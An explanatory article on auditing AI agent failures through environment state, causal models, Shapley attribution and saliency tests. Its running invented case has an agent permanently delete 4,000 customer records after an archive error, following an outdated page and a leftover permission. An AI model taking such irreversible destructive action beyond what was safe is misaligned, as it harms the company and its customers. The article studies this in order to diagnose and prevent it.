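# Explaining AI agent actions by environment state rather than input text

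## Agents, environment state and input text

An AI agent is a language model, or another trained system, that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Companies use agents to edit code, answer customers and update databases. When an agent does something wrong, an auditor, who may be a developer, an investigator or a reviewer, has to find out why. The auditor can examine the text that the model received to find which words made the action more likely, or examine the agent's surroundings to find which facts mattered, such as what a document contained, whether a tool had failed or which permissions the agent held.

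Explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of trained models intelligible, developed around explanations based on input text. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Features to Actions* that for a decade the field dealt mainly with single predictions, in which one fixed input leads to one output. But an agent's failure can develop over dozens of steps, and some of its causes may not appear in any input the model read. An agent's *environment state* is the set of facts about its surroundings at a given moment, whether or not they appear in its input. A *state variable* is one such fact that can take different values, such as whether a file is locked.

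### One cycle of a tool-using agent

A language model by itself only produces text. It reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its *context* is all the text it receives when it chooses its next action. Its output can have effects only if other software, which developers call the harness, connects the model to files, programs and databases. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, counts the tools and instructions that surround the model as part of the harness.

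In each cycle, the harness sends the model its context, which at the start holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model may write out some reasoning before it emits a structured request that names a tool and supplies the arguments. The harness runs the operation, appends the result to the context and calls the model again, until the model stops requesting tools. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the model never runs anything itself and receives only a tool's description and results, never its code. If the operation fails, the harness passes back a result marked as an error, as described in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. *ReAct* (2022) introduced the pattern in which a model alternates written thoughts, which have no effect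 on the environment, with actions and observations.

*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes the agent's history up to step $t$ as $H_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$, where each $o$ is an observation and each $a$ an action, and the next action as a draw from the model given that history, $a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid H_t)$. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of agents in changing environments, gives a rule for the environment. Simplified and put in the same notation, it is $s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t)$, so the next state depends on the current state and the action. Because the state $s_t$ appears in the environment's rule but not in the model's, a fact about the environment can change what the model does only through the context, but it can change the result of the action without appearing in any text.

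A *trace* is the record of a run. Hagar's research harness logs the system prompt, the complete context before each model call, every tool definition and tool call, the memories it selected and inserted, and all changes to workspace files. OpenTelemetry, a standard for monitoring software, also has fields for the system instructions and for the arguments and result of each tool call. In practice, traces are less complete. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists common gaps, including the state that a worker observed, the side effects that a retry inherited from an earlier attempt, and the evidence behind a decision.

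### State, report and belief

Even a complete log of the context records only what the model read, which can differ from what was true and from what the model concluded. *EvoBelief* (2026), a method for agents that revise their picture of the world, uses separate symbols for the environment's hidden state, the observation the environment emits, and what the agent currently takes to be true. The last of these can be called a "belief" without implying anything about the model's inner life.

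An agent's input text can contain outdated information about its environment. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, built a small file system with three log files, each locked or unlocked. The agent must archive the unlocked files and leave the locked ones alone. Occasionally a background job flips a lock, and the agent receives a notice that names the file but not the new value. Suppose that beta.log starts out unlocked, the agent writes itself a note saying so, and a notice then reports that the lock on beta.log has changed. The file is now locked, but nothing in the input text states this, and the old note still says it is unlocked. The model may go on treating the file as unlocked and try to archive it.

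That text is accurate and complete, so a simple program could recover the state of every lock exactly by replaying the history. The error therefore arises in how the agent gets from the text to an action. To estimate how a model represents the lock's state, Mouseli and Moayedi append a question about the lock and compare the probabilities the model gives to "locked" and "unlocked" as the next word. In their experiments, the answer and the action depended on different parts of the prompt, so an agent's answer about the lock may not explain why it moved the file.

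### An invented example: the deleted customer records

In an invented case, a retailer runs an agent that manages its customer database, and an employee asks it to clear out accounts inactive for two years. The agent opens an internal instruction page and reads that staff should archive inactive accounts and, if archiving fails, delete them, because the nightly backup keeps a copy. This was good advice at the time, but the company has since switched off the nightly backup, and nobody has updated the page.

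The agent calls the archive tool, which returns a "service unavailable" error. It then calls the delete tool on 4,000 records. The database carries out the command because the agent's account holds a delete permission left over from an old migration project. No text in the agent's context mentions this permission. The tool reports success, and the records are permanently deleted.

*ERRAND* (2026) deals with agents that receive runbooks, configuration facts and notes on tools at deployment and keep relying on them after the information becomes outdated. Its threat model needs no attacker, because every item was true when the agent received it.

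### Two explanations of the same run

A *token-level* explanation of the deletion would show the context with a score on each token, usually as shading. The darkest passages might be the page's instruction to delete accounts if archiving fails and the word "unavailable" in the error message. The employee's phrase about inactive accounts would have lighter shading, and most of the system prompt would have almost none. Researchers call these scores *saliency* and obtain them in two main ways.

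One way to measure a token's influence on the output is to use gradients. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the analyst computes how much the output would change if those numbers changed slightly. The technique was first used with image classifiers, to find the pixels that most affected the predicted class. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of it to language models and defines the influence of the token at position $t$ as $\lVert v^{\top} J_t \rVert_2$. The matrix $J_t$ holds the rates at which the model's final internal state responds to small changes in that token, and the direction $v$ specifies the aspect of the output under study, such as the score of one particular next word. A single backward pass, the operation that also computes gradients in training, gives the scores of all tokens at once. The analyst needs access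 to the model's weights.

The other approach is to remove part of the input and measure how the model's output changes. Qian and colleagues remove one sentence from the context and record how far the log-probability of the agent's actual action falls. If the model gave the deletion request a probability of 0.60 with the full context and 0.15 without the page's sentence about failed archiving, that sentence would score $\ln 0.60 - \ln 0.15 \approx 1.39$. They also score how well the sentence supports the action on its own, because a sentence can be necessary for an action without being sufficient, and the reverse. Other methods work token by token; *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that swaps each token for plausible alternatives instead of deleting it. Removal doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it takes many runs, and *Applied Explainability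 for Large Language Models* (2026) notes the computing cost on long texts for SHAP, a widely used removal method. Removal and gradient methods can also disagree about the same token, since a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the input and real documents do not change by such small amounts.

How much an auditor would learn from such scores depends on how the run unfolded. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives an example from an airline's customer-service conversation, in which the agent told a customer that "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". Single-pass attribution scored the cancellation tool's result highest, although that result contained nothing about insurance. The claim was based on the customer's stated health reason and on an insurance field in a much earlier tool result. The agent had already condensed both into a statement of its own,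 and the scores did not trace the claim back beyond the agent's later turns.

A *state-level* explanation of the deletion would list facts about the surroundings and give, for each, what difference it made:

| State variable | Value in the run | Had it been otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction page | Outdated | A current page would have told the agent to stop and report the failure |
| Archive service | Unavailable | The agent would have archived the records |
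| Nightly backup | Switched off | The company could have restored the records |
| Delete permission | Held | The database would have refused the command |

The right-hand column describes runs that never happened. The author of an invented case can stipulate what happens in them, but the auditor of a real run has to test it by deliberately changing one variable (an *intervention*) and, where possible, running the agent again from a recorded point (a *replay*). What such a test establishes is a question for causal theory. In the table's rows, the page and the archive error influenced what the agent tried to do, while the actual state of the backup and the permission influenced only the result.

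### What reaches the model as text

The two kinds of explanation overlap for documents and tool results, because these enter the context as text. Both lead the auditor of the deletion run to the instruction page and the archive error. An auditor with only good saliency scores would learn a fair part of what happened. However, the scores would not show that the page was out of date, because that depends on how the page compares with the company's backup system, and the context contains only the page.

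Permissions are less directly reflected in the input text. In its documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, Anthropic explains that the program around the model enforces permission rules, while instructions in a prompt affect only what the model attempts. Some rules do change the context. A rule that forbids an entire tool removes that tool from the context. A rule that forbids only particular uses leaves the tool there and blocks the call when the model makes it, so the refusal may be the first sign of the limit in the text. A permission that the agent does hold can be even less visible. In the deletion run, the first sign of it in the text is the success message, which arrives too late to have influenced the deletion, so the text before the deletion has no token for the permission that could be scored.

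Side effects can stay hidden in the same way. In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test environment on ServiceNow, a platform for running company IT services, with 55 automatic workflows that the agent cannot see. In their worked example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee whose clearance covers both. The first assignment brings the employee above three items, which triggers a workflow that lowers the employee's clearance by one level. The lower clearance triggers another workflow, which takes away equipment the employee is no longer cleared to hold, but the agent receives only success messages.

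*Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems* (2026) gives a rough count of how many effects of security flaws in the open-source software that agents use reach the model. Of 51 effects, 32 were still identifiable in the text that the model saw, 15 entered the tool's return path but were lost before the harness passed the result on, and four never entered a tool result. These proportions may not hold for ordinary state variables such as permissions or backups, but they show that the harness discards information on the way to the model.

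### What an auditor needs to learn

Chaduvula and colleagues summarize practitioners' questions about a failed run as what failed, where, and why. An auditor who wants to prevent future failures also has to ask what change would have prevented this one.

Whether an action is a violation can depend on the environment's state. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) pairs office workflows that end in the same action, where one breaks company policy and the other does not. For example, sending a campaign draft to an outside marketing platform is routine unless internal pricing information was added to the draft at an earlier step. An automatic checker that saw only the final action caught 9% of 100 such violations. A checker that also received the earlier steps and the environment's records, and reconstructed the state from them, caught 96%. The gap is large in part because of the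 design, which kept only cases where no single action revealed the violation. The study did not test saliency scores or human auditors, but its pairs show that an action can look the same whether or not it is harmful. The deletion of 4,000 customer records, for instance, would have been a recoverable nuisance if there had been a working backup.

A run often goes wrong before the damage appears. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) adds the point at which failure became inevitable to the auditor's list. The records were lost at the delete call, but until then the agent could have checked whether a backup existed. The company made its own mistake long before the run began, by leaving the page as it was, and that mistake does not appear in the trace.

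*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) distinguishes agents that misidentify their state, agents that prefer the wrong outcome, and agents that act inconsistently with the information they have. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If the agent deleted the records because it believed the backup existed, better information would have helped. If it would have deleted them anyway, correcting the page would change little, and the fault lies in how the model weighs finishing the task against a permanent loss. Shading on the word "delete" could appear in either case, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

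Several changes would have prevented the loss in the invented case, but some are better than others. Correcting the page repairs only one instruction. Withdrawing the delete permission guards against any text that might lead the agent to delete records, but it also blocks deletions that the company wants. The auditor needs information from outside the context to identify that second option. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) therefore recommends that developers and deployers keep system documentation and tool information for investigators, as well as activity logs. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends that incident reports record whether an agent was acting with a particular user's permissions or under a separate identity with its own permissions.

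## What it means for a state variable to explain an action

Causal theory gives a definite meaning to the claim that the customer records would have survived without the delete permission. The auditor writes down what determines each variable's value, then works out what follows when one value changes.

### Structural causal models

A *structural causal model* consists of variables and equations that relate them. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) separates exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, from endogenous variables, whose values follow from the equations. Each equation works in one direction, like an assignment in a program.

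For the deletion run, let $P=1$ if the agent's account holds the delete permission, $D=1$ if the instruction page is outdated, and $E=1$ if the archive tool returns an error. Let $A=1$ if the agent calls the delete tool and $Y=1$ if the database deletes the records. One possible model is

$$A = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } U < q(D,E)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad Y = A \times P$$

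Here $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that represents the randomness in how a language model samples its output, and $q(D,E)$ is the probability that the agent tries to delete. Suppose $q$ is 0.10 with a current page and a working archive, 0.50 with the outdated page alone, 0.20 with the error alone, and 0.90 with both. The permission appears in the equation for $Y$ because the database checks it, but not in the equation for $A$, because no text in the agent's context mentioned it.

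The chance of deletion is therefore 0 without $P$, 0.10 with $P$ alone, 0.50 with $P$ and $D$, 0.20 with $P$ and $E$, and 0.90 with all three. These numbers are invented. In the earlier account of the case, each change prevented the loss for certain, but an agent that samples its output may delete accounts even with good instructions, for instance because it reads "clear out" as "delete".

An intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Setting $D=0$ while $P$ and $E$ stay at 1 lowers the chance of deletion from 0.90 to 0.20. Comparing old logs might give a different figure, because teams that neglect their instruction pages may also grant permissions freely. Runs with outdated pages would then end in deletion more often partly because of the permissions. An intervention removes this link between outdated pages and permissions.

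A *counterfactual* concerns the particular run that took place. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic et al., 2024) follows the standard three-step method for computing one: infer the random influences from what happened, change the variable, and recompute the outcome. Because the agent deleted the records, $U$ must have been below 0.90. With a current page, the agent would have deleted them only if $U$ had been below 0.20, so the chance that this run would still have ended in deletion is $0.20/0.90 \approx 0.22$. This is slightly higher than the 0.20 that the intervention gives for a fresh run, because the observed deletion rules out values of $U$ of 0.90 or more.

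### Necessary and sufficient causes

Courts often apply the *but-for test*, which Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, describe as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases: an act caused an injury if the injury would not have occurred but for the act. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) treats the idea as a matter of degree. The *probability of necessity* (PN) is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the factor, given that both did occur. The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) is the chance that adding the factor would have produced the outcome in a case where both were absent. In the notation of *Answering Causal Queries at Layer 3 with DiscoSCMs* (2023),

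$$PN = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y), \qquad PS = P(y_x \mid x', y')$$

where $x$ and $y$ mean that the factor and the outcome occurred, a prime means that they did not, and a subscript marks the value that an intervention sets.

With the outdated page and the tool error in place, the permission has a probability of necessity (PN) of 1, because the database never deletes without it, and a probability of sufficiency (PS) of 0.90. The page has a PN of 0.78 and a PS of 0.88. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) regard necessity and sufficiency as the building blocks of every successful explanation. An auditor can use necessity to identify what the company could have changed to save these records, and sufficiency to judge how worried the company should be about another agent that is about to read the same page.

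The 0.78 depends on an assumption as well as on the deletion rates. Suppose the auditor replays the run 100 times with the outdated page and gets 90 deletions, then 100 times with a current page and gets 20. If all 20 would also have happened with the outdated page, the current page prevented 70 of the 90 deletions, which gives 0.78. If instead 10 of the 20 happened in runs where the outdated page would not have led to a deletion, the current page prevented 80 of the 90, which gives 0.89. Tian and Pearl derived general bounds on such probabilities from experimental and observational data, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how partial knowledge of the causal structure can narrow them.

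A single figure requires an assumption about how chance would have carried over from one version of the run to the other. The threshold equation for $A$ contains such an assumption, since any value of $U$ low enough to cause deletion with the current page also causes it with the outdated one. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, instead draw the agent's action afresh when its situation differs from the recorded one, which gives a necessity of 0.80 for the page. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that several models can fit the same observations and still disagree about counterfactuals, and they adopt a condition called noise monotonicity to resolve the disagreement. Ordinary replays, which draw new random numbers each time, cannot show which assumption is right. The choice makes little difference to the figure in this example, but the range widens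 when the two deletion rates are closer together.

### Dividing the credit among several causes

The simplest score for a cause is how much the outcome drops when the auditor removes that cause. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of methods for judging the steps of an agent's run, writes this as $\Delta U(e_i) = U(\tau) - U(\tau[e_i \rightarrow \varnothing])$, where $U(\tau)$ is the value of the run and the second term is its value after a replay without event $e_i$. For the deletion run, the drops are 0.90 for the permission, 0.70 for the page and 0.40 for the tool error. They add up to 2.00, more than the 0.90 chance of deletion, because much of that chance came from the factors acting together and each drop includes the joint part.

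*Shapley values*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the proceeds of cooperation among players in a game, count it once. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the formula

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr)$$

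where $F$ is the set of all factors and $v(C)$ is the outcome when only the factors in $C$ are present. The weights amount to an average over every order in which the factors could arrive. With three factors there are six orders, and each row below shows how much the chance of deletion rises as each factor joins:

| Order of arrival | Permission $P$ | Outdated page $D$ | Tool error $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
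| $P, D, E$ | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| $P, E, D$ | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| $D, P, E$ | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 |
| $D, E, P$ | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| $E, P, D$ | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| $E, D, P$ | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | **0.45** | **0.30** | **0.15** |

The averages sum to 0.90. Shapley proved that this is the only division that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the total; factors with equal effects in every combination get equal shares; a factor that never changes anything gets nothing; and if two games are combined as a weighted sum, their shares combine with the same weights.

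Withdrawing the permission would have cut the chance of deletion by the full 0.90, not by its Shapley value of 0.45. An auditor choosing a repair needs these drops in probability, whereas Shapley values apportion a result among the factors that produced it together. Only experiments can show whether such numbers help people diagnose failures better, since the four conditions do not establish this.

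Three factors have eight combinations, but twenty have more than a million, and each combination needs several replays because the agent's behavior varies. Analysts therefore sample combinations instead of replaying them all. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, estimated the values for the steps of an artificial run in which two steps interacted. Those two steps received 0.44 and 0.45, an irrelevant step received about 0, and the sum was 0.909 against an exact total of 0.91. This test confirms that the estimator works on a model whose causal structure was known in advance, but an auditor of a real agent does not know that structure.

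### Why the agent tried, and why it succeeded

The scores so far explain the deletion, $Y$. An auditor might instead want to explain the attempt, $A$. Because the permission is absent from the equation for $A$, adding it never changes the chance of an attempt. The same calculation then gives different results:

| State variable | Share of the attempt | Share of the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | 0 | 0.45 |
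| Outdated page | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Tool error | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The attempt column sums to 0.80 because the agent would have tried to delete in 10% of runs even without any of the three factors. The permission is the largest cause of the deletion but does not cause the attempt. If the auditor reports only that "the permission caused the failure", the company may withdraw the permission but keep using an agent that still tries to delete customer records in 90% of runs. If the auditor explains only the attempt, the report will omit that withdrawing the permission was the only change certain to prevent the deletion.

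The permission's share is zero because of how this harness works. If the harness hid the delete tool from agents without the permission, the permission would also affect whether an agent attempts the deletion, and its share would no longer be zero.

Beechey and colleagues draw a similar distinction between an agent's behavior and its outcomes, illustrating it with a self-driving car that follows road signs. At the first junction the sign points right and the car turns right, so the sign explains the turn. But the left-hand route is just as long, so the sign doesn't affect the distance traveled. In the deletion case, by contrast, the permission affects the outcome but not the behavior. Their method could not attribute the outcome to the permission, because it scores only what the agent observes and counts an effect on the outcome only if it passes through the agent's choices. The deletion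 column above comes from changing the database's settings, whether or not the agent knows about them.

### Deriving causes from a model of the decision

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) starts from an explicit model of how an agent decides, the *Markov decision process*. It specifies the possible states $s$, the actions $a$, the probability $T(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, the reward $R(s,a,s')$ for that transition, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to each state.

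They turn this process into two structural causal models. One contains the individual facts that make up a state, which they call state factors, and the equations by which those facts determine the state and the state determines the action. It can answer whether the agent turned because the road was wet. The other contains the equations with which a planner computes the worth of each state,

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

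and it can answer whether the agent turned because it expected a large reward or because it thought a skid unlikely. The analyst decides which variables may count as causes and puts the rest into the fixed background.

The search for causes then looks for sets of variables $X$ whose values could have made a difference to the action. It may also change some other variables, the *witness set* $W$, as long as changing those alone leaves the action as it was. If the action changes once $X$ changes too, $X$ is a weak cause, and it is an actual cause if no smaller part of it would do. The score for responsibility is

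$$\rho = \frac{1}{1+|W|}$$

so a variable that can alter the action by itself scores 1, and a variable that needs one accomplice scores ½. Their algorithm, MeanRESP, averages this kind of score over many witness sets. When it works by sampling, its expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\phi(x_p)}{1+\beta}\,\bigl(\phi(x_p)-\phi(x_m)\bigr)\right]$$

where $\phi$ is 1 if the agent still takes the action and 0 if not, $x_p$ is the state with $\beta$ witness variables changed, and $x_m$ is the same state with the candidate cause changed as well. Without the fraction in front, the formula estimates a Shapley value. The fraction gives less weight to imagined situations that lie further from the real one, which suits an auditor who cares about this run more than about every possible combination.

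The method explains what an agent attempts, because it always analyzes the agent's choice of an action in a state. It also assumes that the agent fully observes its state, but a language agent usually does not. Nashed and colleagues note that a neural network has no explicit table of rewards or transition probabilities to inspect. The score for state factors can still be applied to a network, but it then depends on testing changed inputs, as the removal methods do.

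### Splitting the effect of one action

An early action can change the final outcome by changing the environment or by changing what agents do later. Triantafyllou and colleagues separate these routes. Let $\tau$ be the recorded run, $Y$ its outcome, and $Y_a$ the outcome if an agent had taken action $a$ instead at some step. They add a hybrid, $Y_I$, in which the original action stays in place but every later action is the one the agents would have taken after $a$. The total effect then splits as

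$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y_a \mid \tau] - Y}_{\text{total effect}} = \underbrace{\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y_I \mid \tau] - Y\bigr)}_{\text{through later actions}} - \underbrace{\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y_I \mid \tau] - \mathbb{E}[Y_a \mid \tau]\bigr)}_{\text{reverse state-specific effect}}$$

The identity holds because the hybrid term cancels. It would not always hold if the analyst measured the effect through the environment by holding all later actions at their actual values, because the two routes can interact.

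Two variations on the deletion run illustrate the split. If the agent had first exported a copy of the records and then deleted them anyway, the loss would no longer be permanent. The agent's later actions would be the same, so the whole effect would run through the environment. If the agent had instead asked a colleague first, learned that the page was outdated and stopped, the whole effect would run through its later actions, because a deletion would have had the same result in the environment as before.

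The main example is a simulated patient with sepsis, whom a clinician treats with the help of an AI system. The treatment fails, but it would have succeeded with probability 0.82 if the clinician had overridden the AI's recommendation at step 10. Of this 0.82 effect, 0.374 runs through what the clinician and the AI would have done later, and 0.446 through the patient's condition.

They divide the 0.374 between the clinician and the AI with Shapley values, and the 0.446 among the patient's successive states with a measure of uncertainty:

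$$\psi_{S_k} = \frac{\mathrm{ICC}(S_k)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y_I - Y_a \mid \tau)} \times \text{reverse state-specific effect}$$

The *intrinsic causal contribution*, $\mathrm{ICC}(S_k)$, is how much the variance of $Y_I - Y_a$ falls once the analyst also knows the random influences at step $k$. In the sepsis case, step 13 accounts for nearly all of this reduction, so knowing what the patient's condition would have been at that step would remove almost all of the uncertainty about the effect.

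Each $S_k$ is the patient's entire condition at one time step, so the score can single out step 13 without showing an auditor whether the blood pressure or the oxygen level mattered. The measure also divides up uncertainty, so there is nothing to divide when the outcome is certain. For example, a database that always refuses a command without permission adds no uncertainty of its own, even if its refusal matters a great deal.

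### Two documents that say the same thing

Suppose the agent had found the outdated advice on two pages, either of which would have had the full effect alone. Removing one page leaves the chance of deletion at 0.90, so each page scores 0 on the removal test, but removing both lowers the chance to 0.20. An auditor who tests one item at a time would wrongly conclude that neither page contributed to the deletion.

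Shapley values still give the two pages some credit, but the duplication distorts the scores. With four factors instead of three, each page receives about 0.09, the tool error 0.175 and the permission 0.54. Before it was copied, the single page scored 0.30, twice as much as the tool error, whereas each copy now scores about half as much as the error. Treating the two pages as one factor restores the original scores, but the auditor must first notice that they contain the same information.

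Definitions of causation also disagree about such cases. Halpern considers a forest fire that either a dropped match or a lightning strike would have started alone. Under his earlier definitions with Judea Pearl, the match and the lightning are each a cause, but under his modified definition the cause is the two together, and each is only part of it. The modified definition lets the analyst hold other variables at their actual values but not change them, and if the lightning is held fixed, removing the match does not prevent the fire. For the duplicated advice, the modified definition is more useful because it implies that both pages need correcting. The responsibility score of Nashed and colleagues would give each page ½.

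The but-for test also fails when a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. For example, an agent might delete records that a maintenance script would have deleted an hour later. The records would eventually be gone even without the agent's call, yet it was the agent that deleted them. Halpern and Hitchcock show that a model can represent this only if it includes a variable whose value depends on which cause produced the outcome, such as the account name in the database's deletion log. Halpern's modified definition then holds fixed the fact that the script deleted nothing. With that fixed, the records would survive without the agent's call, so the call counts as a cause. This is one practical reason to log who or what made each change.

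Philosophers and computer scientists have not agreed on a definition of actual causation. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, compares twelve formal versions and mentions dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account. But all three of Halpern's versions agree whenever the but-for test succeeds, so the dispute matters mainly for runs with duplicate or competing causes.

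### The choice of variables and of defaults

Once the modeler has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct, but Halpern and Hitchcock argue that the choice of variables is partly subjective. They imagine a traffic accident that an engineer blames on the design of the road, an educator on poor driver training, a sociologist on a nearby pub and a psychologist on the driver's recent breakup. Each answer can be reasonable because each expert has a different model.

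Shapley values depend on which variables the model includes. If the auditor explains permanent loss rather than deletion, the switched-off backup becomes a fourth factor, and the loss requires both it and the permission. The backup and the permission then receive about 0.29 each, the page 0.21 and the tool error 0.11. The permission's score falls from 0.45 to 0.29 although the permission itself has not changed. Such a score is hard to interpret unless the report lists the model's variables, and comparing scores across incidents with different variables would be misleading.

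The values a variable can take also matter. If the model records the permission only as held or not held, it cannot represent a limit of 100 records per call, which might have been the best repair.

Every score also depends on the alternative the auditor chooses to compare with a variable's real value. In the worked example, the auditor compared the outdated page with a current one, which gave a 0.20 chance of deletion. If the auditor had removed the page instead, the agent might have improvised and deleted in 60% of runs, and the page's drop would have been 0.30 instead of 0.70. Only the comparison with a current page predicts what will happen after the company corrects the outdated one.

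An analyst who treats some facts as unknown must choose how to fill them in. Beechey and colleagues mostly average over the situations that the agent meets in practice and that match the known facts. In their road-sign example, the sign's arrow and its stated distance each receive 0.25 of the credit for the right turn, because either is enough to identify which junction the car has reached. The scores would be the same for a car that ignored the distance. Drawing the missing values independently instead gives zero credit to a fact the agent never uses, but it can produce impossible situations, such as an archive service that is running normally and returns an "unavailable" error on every call.

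Li and colleagues face the same choice for actions. They can compare an action with a random one, with that of a fixed reference policy, or with what the same agent typically does. An agent that deletes records in nearly every run would get little blame for a deletion if compared with its own typical behavior, so an auditor would do better to compare it with an agent that behaves acceptably.

Halpern and Hitchcock propose norms as a guide to which causes to name. People rarely name oxygen as the cause of a fire, because its presence is normal, and they consider only alternatives at least as normal as what happened. But "normal" can mean statistically common or what the rules require, and the two can conflict. If most of the company's agents hold leftover permissions, the permission in this case was common but against good practice. An auditor who goes by frequency would treat it as background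 and leave it out of the report.

### Causes that act only through earlier steps

Suppose the agent read the outdated page early in the run and wrote itself the plan "If archiving fails, delete." Ten steps later the archive tool failed and the agent followed the plan. If the auditor removes the page from the context just before the delete call, the page scores zero, because the plan is still there and the deletion is as likely as before. If the auditor instead corrects the page before the agent reads it and replays the run from there, the chance of deletion falls by the full 0.70.

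Attribution methods for language agents differ in how far back they trace an action's causes, so two methods can give different results that are both correct. For example, a page can have no direct effect on the agent's final step but a large effect through its plan. Shah observes that an agent usually decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one that carries it out, and therefore intervenes on a step and runs the agent forward from there.

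Adding the plan to the list of factors can also mislead the auditor. If the auditor sets the page and the plan independently, only the plan affects the last step, so it gets the whole 0.30 and the page gets zero, although the agent would never have written the plan without the page. A company relying on these scores would focus on the agent's notes instead of the page, so the next agent would read the same page and write the same plan.

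The split between agents has the same weakness. In one experiment by Triantafyllou and colleagues, a language model planner instructed two other agents, which moved objects around a grid. When the experimenters made one mover pick up a different object, the planner responded with a new instruction. The method still gave the planner no share of the effect, because its instructions could reach the environment only through the movers' actions, which the method credited to the movers. A planner that passes on a bad instruction to a team of language agents could escape blame in the same way.

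An early action can also matter because it determines whether later actions affect the outcome. Li and colleagues built a small test in which the first action leads to one of two branches. The last action determines the reward on one branch, and a coin toss determines it on the other. A correct method should give the last action no credit on the coin-toss branch, and should give the first action more credit when it leads to the other branch. Of the methods they tested, only their own did both. It replaces sets of actions, recomputes the rest of the run, and keeps the recorded random events wherever the new run coincides with the old one. The analyst must therefore be able to restart the environment from any step, which is possible in a simulator but generally not with a live customer database.

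## Tests of saliency and feature scores on agents

Researchers can restart a video game from any point and change anything in it, so games are convenient for testing whether saliency explains what an agent does. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) ran such tests on agents that had learned Atari games by trial and error. The agent's input is an image of the screen, and a saliency map highlights the parts of the image that most affect its choice of move. The program draws each image from a stored game state, which includes the position of every object. A language agent's input is similar, since its harness produces text from only part of the environment's state.

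### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents, in 11 of the papers, that rested on saliency maps. In all 46, researchers took the highlighted areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behavior. One paper reported that a racing agent recognized dawn from the colors of the sky and prepared for the next race. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence. In one case, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorized its route, so they put an extra pellet right beside the route, and the agent didn't eat it. Other claims were hard to test. One paper explained that an agent had shot a diver because it mistook the diver for an enemy, but it is unclear what observation could prove that wrong.

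Saliency methods work by altering pixels, for instance by blurring a patch of the screen, and measuring how the network's output changes. The game could never have drawn most of these altered images, so the network's response to them may reveal little about how it plays. Atrey and colleagues changed the game state instead and let the program draw the new screen. They distinguish three classes of intervention, which have rough counterparts in the invented case of the deleted customer records:

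| Intervention | What it changes | Example in a game | Counterpart in the deletion run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Only the pixels | Adding visual noise | Deleting the word "unavailable" from the context while the archive is still down |
| Semantics-preserving | The pixels and the game state, but not the concept under study | Mirroring the layout | Moving the same outdated advice to another page |
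| Fat-hand | The pixels, the game state and, unintentionally, the concept under study | Teleporting the player | Rewriting the whole page to test one sentence of it |

Researchers can use semantics-preserving interventions to test whether an agent has learned to recognize a certain kind of object. If it has, the object should stay about equally salient when it moves.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top layers. Atrey and colleagues tested the popular explanation that skilled agents learn to aim at tunnels. The saliency map of one frame highlighted the tunnel strongly, but when they shifted the wall sideways, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Because the paddle had been on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, and the highlighting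 still did not mirror the original pattern. The agent may aim at tunnels in some positions, but the map is not evidence that it has learned to do so in general.

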